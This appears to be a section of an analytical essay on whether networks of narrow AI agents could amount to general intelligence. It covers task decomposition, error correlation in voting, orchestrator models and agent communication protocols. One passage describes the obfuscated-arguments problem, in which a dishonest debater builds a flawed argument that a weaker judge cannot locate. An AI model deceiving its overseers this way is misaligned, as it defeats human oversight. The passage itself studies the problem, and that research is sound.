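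A later experiment by Ought (2020) divided the work of judging whether a claim about a film review was true. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim, a few subclaims that supported it, and quotations that supported those. Another expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the system accepted the claim only if every step seemed likely enough. With no evidence, people guessed correctly on 20 of 51 claims. With subclaims and quotations, the system classified 34 of 49 correctly, or 69%. However, Ought chose the settings for combining the judgements after seeing the results, and with other settings the accuracy was as low as 55%.

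Dividing the task caused some of the mistakes. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The judges saw quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats", which fitted the claim. The evidence against it, such as one character being a college graduate, was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. Anyone who read the whole review could have combined this evidence.

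The workers in both experiments were people, so they were narrow only in how much they could see or how much time they had. The patchwork hypothesis requires workers who are also narrow in skill, and dividing a task among them seems harder. Ought's results don't rule out the hypothesis, since the trees were tiny and Ought expected larger ones to work better, but the results give little reason for confidence in it.

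### Divided work that nobody can check

Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes found a further problem while studying debates in which two debaters argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge can't follow the whole argument, so the debaters split it into smaller claims and the judge checks a few. In human debates about physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the mistake. Christiano and Barnes, who had hoped that an honest debater could always point to the claim where a false argument went wrong, called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

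Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, though nobody has published what they are. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so it has no prime factors. At least one of the two claims is false. But an opponent who could always tell which one to attack could find the factors by repeating the exercise with different values of *X*, which no known method can do in practice. They thought a judge might see through this example, but that the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

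Even if every member of a network is honest, its plan may contain a question that none of them can answer, and one may answer it anyway. If a plan has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 50 at random will find the mistake only 5% of the time, even if the checker never misses. To find it reliably, the network has to check every step or have some idea of where mistakes are likely. Theorists have designed debate protocols that reduce this problem, though they don't show that it rarely matters in practice. It matters less when the final result is easy to test, as with a program that can be run to see whether it works.

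### How errors add up

Dividing a task doesn't guarantee that its parts are easy. When EleutherAI, a research group, tried factored cognition on nested arithmetic with an early language model, mistakes increased as the nesting got deeper. The group took this as a sign that the individual steps had become too complex for the model. Even when every part is easy, a long task has many steps, and a mistake in any one of them can spoil the answer.

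If a worker succeeds at each step with probability *p* and the errors are independent, it completes *s* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*s*. At 99% per step, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. If three workers instead take a majority vote at every step, the vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or about 99.97%. They then complete 100 steps without a mistake 97% of the time and 1,000 steps 74% of the time.

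Voting removes only the errors that workers make separately. Suppose each worker errs on one step in 100, and one in ten of those errors is shared by all the workers. Then they all give the same wrong answer on one step in 1,000, and adding more workers cannot fix those steps.

| Steps | One worker | Majority of three, independent errors | Any number of workers, one error in ten shared |
|---|---|---|---|
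| 100 | 37% | 97% | At most 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | At most 37% |

On the longer task, a thousand workers with a few shared errors would do worse than three without any.

Copies of one model make many of the same errors because they have the same weights and usually see the same prompt. A common measure of this effect is the number of independent workers a team is equivalent to, which is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) for *N* workers whose errors have an average correlation ρ. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which reports lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, notes that at a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The paper rejects the intuitive remedy of telling each copy to use a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards.

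The correlation between errors can be far higher than 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses 2.5 million answers that 15 open models gave to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by 74–79% if the model's answers to each question had been too high as often as too low.

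The copies' answers to any given question varied independently around the model's typical answer, which was often wrong by a lot. Letting the copies debate reduced their disagreement by 93% but didn't change the error they shared. So a team that agrees after discussion isn't much more likely to be right.

Combining different models helps a little more. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the group had no reliable way to identify which model was right.

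### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known demonstration that a large task can be divided among narrow workers. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves. Leading reasoning models in 2025 were reliable up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues' system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without making a mistake.

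Each move went to a new agent, which saw only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent returned the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passed to the next agent. For each move, the scaffold kept requesting answers until one had been given three more times than any other. It also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because confused reasoning tended to run long.

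If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the first answer to get *k* votes ahead is right with probability

> 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the rate measured for answers of normal length, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. Each extra vote in the lead allows a task about 1,000 times as long, so the required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task.

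All the agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The run needed at least three answers per move, or over 3.1 million in total. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Giving each agent more moves would have raised the cost, because two long answers count as matching votes only if they are the same throughout. By their formula, at 99% accuracy per move, giving each agent 1,000 moves would cost over 10,000 times as much as giving it one.

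Voting worked because the errors were mostly independent. When the model was run twice on the same 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. But one move in the full run took 18 votes to settle. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model had read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top, when the top disk was disk 2. If that mistake had been slightly more common than the right answer, adding votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

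Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that no single-agent system could reach. Whether a single agent could reach it depends on what that agent is allowed to do. The million agents had the same weights and nearly the same prompt, so one agent that cleared its memory after each move and answered several times would have done the same work. An agent with a code interpreter could write a short program instead. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program would solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how reliably models can carry out many steps. The experiment is impressive as a test of that reliability, but it doesn't show whether agents with different skills can combine them, because every agent had the same skills.

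### Which tasks divide

Searching is the easiest kind of work to divide, since one agent can read a company's filings without knowing what another has found in the news. Combining the findings is harder. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) studied records of 600 web-research runs, in which the median run turned up about 126 sources and followed up eight. In He's model of a team, agents at the bottom find things and each level above summarises what it receives. The paper estimates that a single finding survives one summary 57% of the time and that agents misunderstand about one in sixteen instructions from other agents. A team with two levels would therefore deliver about 54% of what one agent reading everything would, and a team with three levels about 29%.

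These estimates of the losses are probably too high. The 57% is based on how often an agent mentioned a lone search result in its next message, but an agent may ignore a result because it is useless. The comparison also assumes that the team and the single agent find the same amount, but people usually divide a search to find more in the same time. Dividing also helps protect the top agent from errors that would stay in its memory for the rest of the task, because with 10,000 findings and two levels it reads only 100 summaries. When this benefit is included, two or three levels work best in the model.

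Long chains of dependent steps also divide well if each step needs only a short description of the current state. The Hanoi puzzle is an extreme case. A more practical example is *AutoMOOSE* (2026), a system that simulates how the internal structure of materials changes. Its agents handle fixed stages, including writing the input, running the simulation, looking for faults and extracting the results. The single agent used for comparison never reached the later stages. The paper claims only that specialised agents complete steps in this workflow that a single agent doesn't complete reliably, not that several agents are generally better than one.

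Voting may work better on chains of this kind than on questions of knowledge. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an exact procedure for several tasks, including a version of the Hanoi puzzle with shuffled labels, and their accuracy still fell as the tasks got longer. The pattern fitted a build-up of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning. Voting can correct random slips, but it can't do much when a model has the wrong idea about Colombian law, because its copies have the same idea.

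Work is much harder to divide when its parts become clear only along the way. Someone developing a scientific theory doesn't know at the start which concepts it will need, and a designer may find halfway through that two parts of a product should have been one. The proof system *QED* (2026) faces this problem in mathematics. For hard problems, one agent writes a plan in which every step is a precise mathematical statement, and another tries to prove the steps. If the proof fails, the system retries the same plan, revises it, or discards it and divides the problem differently. One example configuration lets it divide the problem up to three times before giving up.

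*QED*'s plans also mark the "key step", the newest and hardest part of the proof. Such steps limit how much dividing a task can help, unlike in the Hanoi puzzle, where all million moves are equally easy. Splitting a proof into twenty steps may leave nineteen routine ones and one nearly as hard as the whole problem. A network can finish the proof only if some member can do that step or split it further. If hard tasks usually have a part like this, a network of narrow workers needs a very strong member for each kind of hard part. The more kinds one member can handle, the closer it is to being general.

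Many jobs mix all three kinds of work. A company preparing a new product can divide the market research among many agents and follow a fixed procedure for the accounts. The decision about what to build depends on both and may change what the research and accounts should cover.

### When a person supplies the plan

The Hanoi agents didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle because every prompt contained the strategy, which was to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that leaves it in place. Meyerson and colleagues also assume that the division into steps is known in advance. Their employer, Cognizant, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" in its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), and leaves planning and generating ideas for later work.

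A network that follows a plan written by people deserves credit for carrying it out. But planning is cognitive work, so a test of general ability has to leave the plan out of the network's score, like any other cognitive help from people. A payroll office may pay everyone correctly by following a manual that somebody else wrote, but that record is little evidence of how it would handle a situation the manual didn't cover.

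In this case the help was small, because the strategy was the one models most often produced when they weren't given one, which isn't surprising for such a famous puzzle. The researchers contributed more by deciding that each step should be one move and that the only information an agent needed was the position of the disks. Those decisions are easy for the Tower of Hanoi but much harder for a task like a merger, where it may be unclear for weeks which facts matter.

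Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the agents divided the task themselves. GPT-4.1-mini agents proposed ways to split each multiplication problem in two, voted on the proposals, solved the pieces and combined them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. No person had to plan the split, but multiplication is a task that schoolchildren learn to break into smaller steps. For an unfamiliar task, the component that finds a good division may need much broader abilities than the workers it directs.

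## Whether the orchestrator must itself be generally intelligent

In the example of the financial report, agent A decides what the report needs, which agent should supply each part and whether the results make sense. To do this for every task people do, A would have to divide unfamiliar problems sensibly, know which agent could solve each piece and recognise bad answers. An agent with all those abilities already seems generally intelligent, and the other agents would mostly save it time and money. If A can't do this for every task, the network is general only if something else in it supplies the missing competence.

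A generally intelligent orchestrator would contradict the patchwork hypothesis, which requires every member of the network, including the orchestrator, to be sub-AGI. There is a narrow exception, because organising work and doing it are different skills. A film producer can hire a composer and a camera crew without being able to write music or light a scene. An orchestrator might plan well in every field but be unable to see, hear or remember what happened yesterday. It would then be sub-AGI on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and a network that supplied the missing abilities would technically qualify. But that network would closely resemble a single, nearly general model with a few aids, and its developer would have strong reason to build those abilities into the next version. The hypothesis is much stronger if a narrow orchestrator is enough.

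### What an orchestrator has to do

"Orchestration" covers several jobs that need different amounts of general ability. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) separates routing, which determines which agent acts next, from the structure in which the agents work. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for models that manage other agents, lists six operations, including sending images to a model that can process them and giving each agent only the permissions it needs. The important jobs for the dilemma are routing, planning, checking and integrating.

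Routing requires less general ability than an orchestrator's other tasks. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun et al., 2025) used a coordinator with only 0.6 billion parameters, of which fewer than 20,000 were trained. At each turn, the coordinator reads the conversation so far, picks one of seven larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and makes it the thinker, worker or verifier. The thinker plans, the worker carries out a step, and the verifier accepts the answer or asks for a revision. The system discards any text the coordinator writes. On three of four benchmarks, the system scored close to an ideal router, which always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. So a tiny model can route very well, but the larger models did all the planning and checking, and these results give little sign of abilities that none of them had alone.

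Of the orchestrator's jobs, planning probably requires the most general intelligence. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) never works on the task itself and can only delegate or finish. But each time it delegates, it has to put together instructions, background information, tools and a model for the new agent, so it has to understand the work well enough to describe it.

Checking work can be far easier than doing it when someone has stated in advance exactly what counts as a right answer. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and a simple program can verify a formal proof without being able to find one. Agent A could likewise catch a wrong total by adding up the figures again. But checking can be about as hard as doing the work when the likely mistake is an omission. If the report leaves out a lawsuit that could bankrupt the company, A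 has to know that lawsuits matter and suspect that there might be one, which is a good part of what an analyst knows.

Integrating the results is also hard. *ClawArena-Team* scores only the final answer, so a main agent that faithfully passes on correct reports can still fail. If agent B correctly gives the size of a market in euros and agent C correctly gives a company's revenue in dollars, the main agent will still get the market share wrong if it doesn't convert one of them. Converting currencies is simple, but reconciling a lawyer's advice with an engineer's takes some understanding of both fields. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) adds the related decisions of whether the orchestrator may overrule a worker and when the group should stop.

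### Small models trained to orchestrate

If training can teach these jobs to a small model, the orchestrator doesn't need to be general. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA to call search, a code interpreter and other models, including GPT-5. They rewarded it for right answers, low cost, speed and following the user's preferences about tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many disciplines, it scored 37.1%, against 35.1% for GPT-5 using search and code. It also led by 76.3% to 74.0% on FRAMES, a test of factual reasoning, and by 80.2% to 77.7% on τ²-Bench, which tests the use of functions such as flight lookup. On the first two tests, it cost an average of 9.2 cents per question, against 30.2 cents for GPT-5. The lead on τ²-Bench is doubtful, because OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5, a result that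 Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce.

When GPT-5 orchestrated the same set of tools and models, it scored 21.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, well below its score with search and code alone, because it kept delegating to the smaller GPT-5-mini. A capable model can evidently be a poor orchestrator if it lacks information about each worker's strengths.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to write plans of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, a worker model and a list of the earlier results that the worker may see. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned one model to devise an algorithm and another to implement it. The workers were identified to it only by number, so it had to learn their strengths by trying them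 on 960 training problems with known answers.

The Conductor's workers were the same seven models that TRINITY used. The Conductor averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best worker. In a cheaper setting with short answers, the Conductor cost about 0.9 cents per question on a test of general knowledge. Asking GPT-5 five times and taking the most common answer cost 1.4 cents, so a single GPT-5 answer would have cost roughly a third as much as the Conductor's.

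Much of the Conductor's gain over GPT-5 comes from picking the right model. On three benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, GPT-5 averaged 68.6% and the Conductor 72.9%. Using the best worker for each benchmark, without dividing any tasks, would have raised the average to 71.0%, more than half of the gain. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that could choose workers but had to tell each one to solve the whole question. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point on three benchmarks and by 5.7 points on a programming benchmark. Writing good instructions therefore seems to matter mostly for tasks with many detailed requirements.

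Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a smarter orchestrator might suddenly turn a network into AGI, and they cite several orchestrators. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, which chooses the next agent at each step. Its training rewards good results and penalises computation. With a pool of large models including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, training raised its average score from 0.69 to 0.77 out of 1. In almost all settings, training also reduced the number of tokens used.

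But this orchestrator started as a 70-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA had built to score answers. When Dang and colleagues gave it a pool of small models, it was at least five times as large as any of them, and training raised the group's average score only from 0.627 to 0.632. The best small model averaged 0.42 by itself, but the group had search and a code interpreter, which the single models apparently lacked, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from orchestration.

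The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters are far from general, so an orchestrator can be narrow. But frontier generalists among the workers supplied most of the competence they lacked. None of those workers was AGI in 2025, so such a network could in principle satisfy the patchwork hypothesis. It would have little time to do so, because its lead over its best member was only 2 or 3 points. Nielsen and colleagues praise this lead as being as large as the improvement from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 on two of the benchmarks, but OpenAI released those models about four months apart, so a customer could have had a similar gain by waiting for the next model.

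One of their experiments is better evidence for networks. They trained a Conductor on varying sets of workers and then gave it only the open models, all weaker than Claude Sonnet 4. With short answers and minimal reasoning for every model, the group beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%. So weaker models can together beat a stronger one, at least when the stronger one's reasoning is limited. But the open models were mostly generalists, not narrow specialists.

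### Workflows designed by people

A network can also do without a capable orchestrator if people decide in advance which agent does what. A company that produces the same financial report every quarter doesn't need an orchestrator to work out the steps each time. This is often the sensible choice in business, but it doesn't avoid the dilemma, because people did the planning and the workflow covers only the tasks they foresaw.

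Fixed workflows can even make a group perform worse than one of its members alone. In Mixture-of-Agents, every model answers the question and one model then merges the answers. When Nielsen and colleagues tested this method with their seven workers on a programming benchmark, it scored 38.6%, while GPT-5 alone scored 57.5%. Wrong solutions from the weaker models often misled the merging model. The comparison is a little unfair because they chose the merging model at random, so a weak model sometimes produced the final answer. Dang and colleagues found a similar loss with MacNet, which passes work through a fixed network of agents. With a small Llama model in every position, it averaged 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the same model alone.

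A developer could collect thousands of workflows and train a small router to choose among them. This might cover much office work, as a large company's manuals do. Someone would still have to design a new workflow for any task that fits none of them. *ClawArena-Team* gives the main agent a tool for writing such a workflow as a program while it works, but an agent that can do this well for any task is itself a general planner.

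The alternative is one workflow general enough for every task, such as TRINITY's cycle of thinking, working and verifying. The people who designed the cycle didn't have to foresee the tasks. It can handle many kinds of question only because the models that fill its three roles are generalists. If the thinker knew only chemistry, it couldn't plan how to solve a tax problem.

### Coordination without a planner

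Markets coordinate people without a central planner, and an open network of agents might work the same way. In a 1945 essay, Friedrich Hayek explained that when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, although hardly any of them know why it is scarce. If agents paid each other, growing demand for translation could likewise raise its price, leading some agents to buy less of it and others to start offering it.

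However, an agent can learn from a price only that tin is scarce. A can maker still has to work out that aluminium might replace it. Hayek's traders could do this because they were people, with general intelligence and detailed knowledge of their own trades. A market of narrow agents would have the same prices but might contain no agent able to think of the substitute.

The Contract Net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, applied a similar idea to networks of computers. A manager announces a task, agents that can do it send bids, and the manager gives the contract to the best bidder. The winner can split its task further and become a manager too. No agent has to understand the whole job, so the protocol is an alternative to a single orchestrator. But each manager still has to divide its own task, compare the bids and judge the work. The protocol handles much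 of the routing and spreads the planning over many agents, but it can't supply a plan that none of them is able to make.

Eric Baum went further in the 1990s with Hayek, a system in which simple programs competed to solve puzzles without a manager. The programs bid for the right to make the next moves. The highest bidder paid its bid to the previous winner, made its moves, and then received the next winner's bid. The program that finished the puzzle got a reward from outside. A program that bought a position for 10 and sold the improved position for 14 would make a profit of 4, so programs earned money by leaving the puzzle in a state that others could use. Programs that ran out of money disappeared, and successful ones produced altered copies of themselves.

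Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in 2000 that an economy of this kind, starting from random code, had learned to solve almost all of a set of block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods could handle goal stacks of at most 8 blocks. The economy's simple parts had found a division of labour that nobody designed. But the same approach got only about halfway through unscrambling a Rubik's Cube and solved only some of a collection of commercial puzzles. One likely reason is that solving a cube often requires moves that seem to undo earlier progress, and a program can sell such a position at a profit only if another program already knows how to continue from it.

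The block-stacking economy also had an exact test of success, and its agents could practise the same kind of puzzle many times, but a company planning a merger has neither advantage. The system would need someone to judge which advice deserved payment, and that judge would need much of the competence the market was supposed to replace.

### When agents settle into roles by themselves

Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, asks when a population of agents would divide into roles without an orchestrator, and applies the answer to the patchwork hypothesis. In the paper's mathematical model, agents meet in pairs and each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Without roles, the best stable strategy is for each agent to choose at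 random, which gives an average of 2.5.

To do better, the agents need a way to know who should go. Each has a record of its past choices, which slowly fades. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy signal of the difference between their records. The one that appears to rank higher goes, the other defers, and both choices feed back into the records. Small accidental differences can therefore grow into stable roles. For a single kind of situation of standard strength, they grow if this quantity, the loop gain, is greater than 1:

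> Λ = (2β/γ) · η · (1 − ρ)/σ

Here β is how strongly choices change the record, γ is how fast the record fades, η is how well an agent uses the signal, and σ is the noise in the signal. The correlation ρ describes how the system matches partners. It is 0 if the system matches agents at random, close to 1 if it pairs agents of similar rank, and close to −1 if it pairs high-ranked agents with low-ranked ones.

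Suppose β equals γ, σ is 1, matching is random, and agents look at the signal once, which makes η about 0.4. The loop gain is then 0.8, and differences fade. If the platform's operator halves the noise, the loop gain rises to 1.6 and the population splits into leaders and followers. Pairing high ranks with low ones would have the same effect. Better coordination alone can therefore produce organised roles without changing any agent. Puelma Touzel concludes that tests of individual agents would miss the transition.

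The result for crude agents is less favourable to networks. Even the best matching can only double the loop gain, so roles form only if η is greater than σγ/(4β), which is 0.25 in this example. Agents slightly above this threshold can sustain only a few roles, or as Puelma Touzel puts it, "a coder and a reviewer, not an organization". The threshold depends on the noise and on how long records last, both of which the operator controls. Halving the noise halves the ability that agents need.

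The model assumes a very large population of otherwise identical agents, honest signals, a fixed set of situations, and tasks that reward complementary roles. Its simulations don't use language models. A more important limit for the orchestrator dilemma is that η measures how well an agent reads a signal, not how well it does a job. Agents that can't program won't learn how by splitting into coders and reviewers. If the model is right, a network may be able to assign work without an orchestrator, but it would still need members that can plan, check and integrate the work.

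### Replacing the orchestrator, then the workers

The dilemma suggests an experiment for any network that passes a test of general ability. Researchers could repeat the test with a weaker orchestrator, then with the original orchestrator and weaker workers, keeping everything else the same. If the network loses its generality in only one of these runs, the part weakened in that run was supplying it. If it loses its generality in both, it needed competence in both parts. If it stays general in both, its generality may come from the tools or from the people who designed the workflow.

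If the workers matter, the next step is to remove them one at a time. In a network of specialists, each removal should impair performance in only one field, such as law or chemistry. If removing one model ruins performance in nearly every field, that model supplied most of the network's ability. If several generalists can substitute for one another, the experimenter has to remove them together.

Su and colleagues published enough results for a rough version of the test, although the results cover three benchmarks rather than general ability. They ran both their trained orchestrator and the model it was trained from with two sets of workers. The strongest worker was GPT-5 in one set and probably Claude Opus 4.1 in the other.

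| Strongest worker | Test | That worker alone, with basic tools | Untrained orchestrator and all workers | Trained orchestrator and all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 35.1% | 30.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 74.0% | 68.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | τ²-Bench | 77.7% | 72.3% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 19.8% | 12.6% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | FRAMES | 63.5% | 34.9% | 73.8% |
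| Claude Opus 4.1 | τ²-Bench | 46.0% | 38.3% | 48.8% |

In five of the six rows, the trained orchestrator's group scores 2 to 3 points more than its strongest worker alone. Changing the workers lowers the group's score by 15 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 31 on τ²-Bench, while changing the orchestrator lowers it by 7 or 8. On those tests, the group is about as good as its best worker. The exception is FRAMES, where the trained orchestrator loses only 2.5 points with the other workers and beats the untrained one by 39 points with the same workers, so orchestration matters for some tasks.

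The untrained orchestrator is a flawed substitute for a less intelligent one, because it is the same size as the trained one and lacks practice rather than general ability. GPT-5's poor results as an orchestrator have a similar problem, since it has general ability but was not trained for the role. A fair test would train a smaller model in the same way, as Nielsen and colleagues did with a 3-billion-parameter Conductor. It learned to choose the same workers as the larger Conductor and still beat every other method they compared, but it scored lower on programming because its instructions were worse. When they instead replaced all the workers with GPT-5, the group averaged 69.8% on the three benchmarks, compared with 72.9% for the full group and 68.6% for GPT-5 alone, so most of the gain came from having different models available.

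When every model is small, the orchestrator can limit the group more than the workers do. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a group led by an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that reasoned before acting scored about 23% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. The score hardly changed when the workers shrank from 32 billion parameters to 1.7 billion, and the paper concludes that planning was the bottleneck. But a group that scores 23% is too far from general for the test to show which part would have to supply general ability. The higher-scoring groups tested by Su and colleagues and by Nielsen and colleagues nearly all had a frontier generalist among the workers, and neither team replaced those generalists with narrow specialists.

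## Communication standards and the argument from network effects

Before one agent can use another's skills, it has to find the other agent, learn what it can do and exchange work with it. Developers used to write custom software to do this for each pair of agents from different makers, but two open standards now cover most of it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Tomašev and colleagues call such protocols a "critical enabler" of patchwork AGI, and suggest that their spread may increase general capability as much as improvements in the agents' own skills.

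### One request through both protocols

Suppose agent A, which prepares the financial report, belongs to an investment firm. Agent C, which extracts figures from filings, belongs to a data company that the firm has never dealt with.

A starts by reading C's agent card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an agent card is a structured description of what an agent can do and how to reach it, which other agents can read without a person arranging the contact. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed cards, so A can verify that the data company published C's card. The signature isn't evidence that C reads filings well, so A would have to learn that from experience, as Nielsen and colleagues' orchestrator did with its workers.

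A then logs in using a method the data company accepts and sends C a task, such as extracting five years of revenue and net income for ten companies. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) points out that agents can delegate this way without sharing internal memory, so C sees only what A sends and A sees none of C's notes.

C needs the filings, which are in a publisher's database. The publisher runs an MCP server, a program that offers the database's functions as tools in the standard format. C can first check what the server offers, but doesn't have to. Each request includes the protocol version, the identity and capabilities of the software making it, the name of the tool and the inputs. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026), which announced the current version in July, gives an example request that uses a "search" tool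 to look for otters. C's request would contain a company and a year instead. Each request is complete, so any of the publisher's machines can answer it without a record of earlier ones.

C's login details work only with the authorization service that issued them, so C can't use them to get into anyone else's database. If somebody has to approve a charge for the search, the server returns a question, and C repeats the request with the answer attached. If the search is slow, C can check on it later. Once the filings arrive, C's scaffold adds them to the model's context like any other tool result. C extracts the figures and returns them to A as the result of the task.

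The protocols differ mainly in who decides how to do the work. The publisher's server runs a function that C has chosen, while C plans its own work for A. But the data company could also offer C through an MCP server, as a tool called "extract figures", and A might not detect the difference. The choice of protocol therefore doesn't settle whether a system is one agent with tools or a network of agents.

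Neither protocol ensures that A and C mean the same thing by "revenue". Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer quoted by the Linux Foundation, calls A2A a "syntactic layer" and considers richer semantics future work.

### Who runs the standards and who uses them

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. A year later it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with Block and OpenAI, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A two months later, and in August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. Rival companies now develop both standards under one organisation,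 which makes a split into incompatible versions less likely.

MCP has spread quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because automated builds often fetch the same package repeatedly. Figures for actual use are rarer. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August, but gives no absolute number. Some of that growth may come from requests that need several calls, such as preparing for a meeting, which can involve a calendar, a chat service, an email account and a file store.

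The evidence for A2A is weaker. The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported it, up from more than 50 a year earlier, and the Agentic AI Foundation gave the same figure in August. But an organisation can support a standard without using it much, and neither announcement gives the number of tasks that agents pass to one another. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, and Huawei uses it between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. The best-measured growth is in agents calling tools, which would happen on the single-model path too, while the patchwork hypothesis depends more on agents calling other agents.

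### From connectors to network effects

A standard saves the most work when many agents need many tools. If 50 agents each need 200 tools, developers without a standard have to write a connector for every combination, or 10,000 in all. With a standard, each agent and each tool needs only one connector, or 250 in all. Adding another tool then takes one connector instead of 50. The real saving is smaller, since developers would not have connected every agent to every tool.

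According to the network-effects argument, once agents can connect easily, a new translation agent can help every other agent at once, which makes the network more attractive to the owner of the next agent. Tomašev and colleagues write that collective intelligence may grow with the number of agents and the density of their interactions, given enough computing power.

Three well-known formulas estimate how a network's value grows with its number of members, *n*. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet networking standard, proposed *n*², because *n* members can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his co-authors objected that most pairs are worth very little. If a member's best contact is worth 1, the next best 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, that member's total grows only like the logarithm of *n*, and the network's total grows like *n* log *n*. The computer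 scientist David Reed counted groups instead of pairs and proposed 2^*n*, the number of subsets of *n* members.

| Formula | 10 members | 100 members | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalfe, *n*² | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| Odlyzko, *n* log *n* (base 10) | 10 | 200 | 20 times |
| Reed, 2^*n* | 1,024 | About 1.3 × 10^30 | About 10^27 times |

The three formulas give very different results, but which is best hardly matters for general AI, because they all count possible links or groups. A network's range of abilities depends on what its members can do, so growing from 10 agents to 100 doesn't widen that range if all the agents have the same gaps, as in the earlier coverage calculation.

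Metcalfe's formula is more plausible for telephones than for agents, because each new subscriber is a different person whom somebody might want to call. A second copy of an agent adds no new skill to the group, and even an agent with a unique skill adds only that one. All 99 other members may benefit from it, so the total benefit is large, but general ability depends on how many kinds of task the group can do, not on how many members want each one done.

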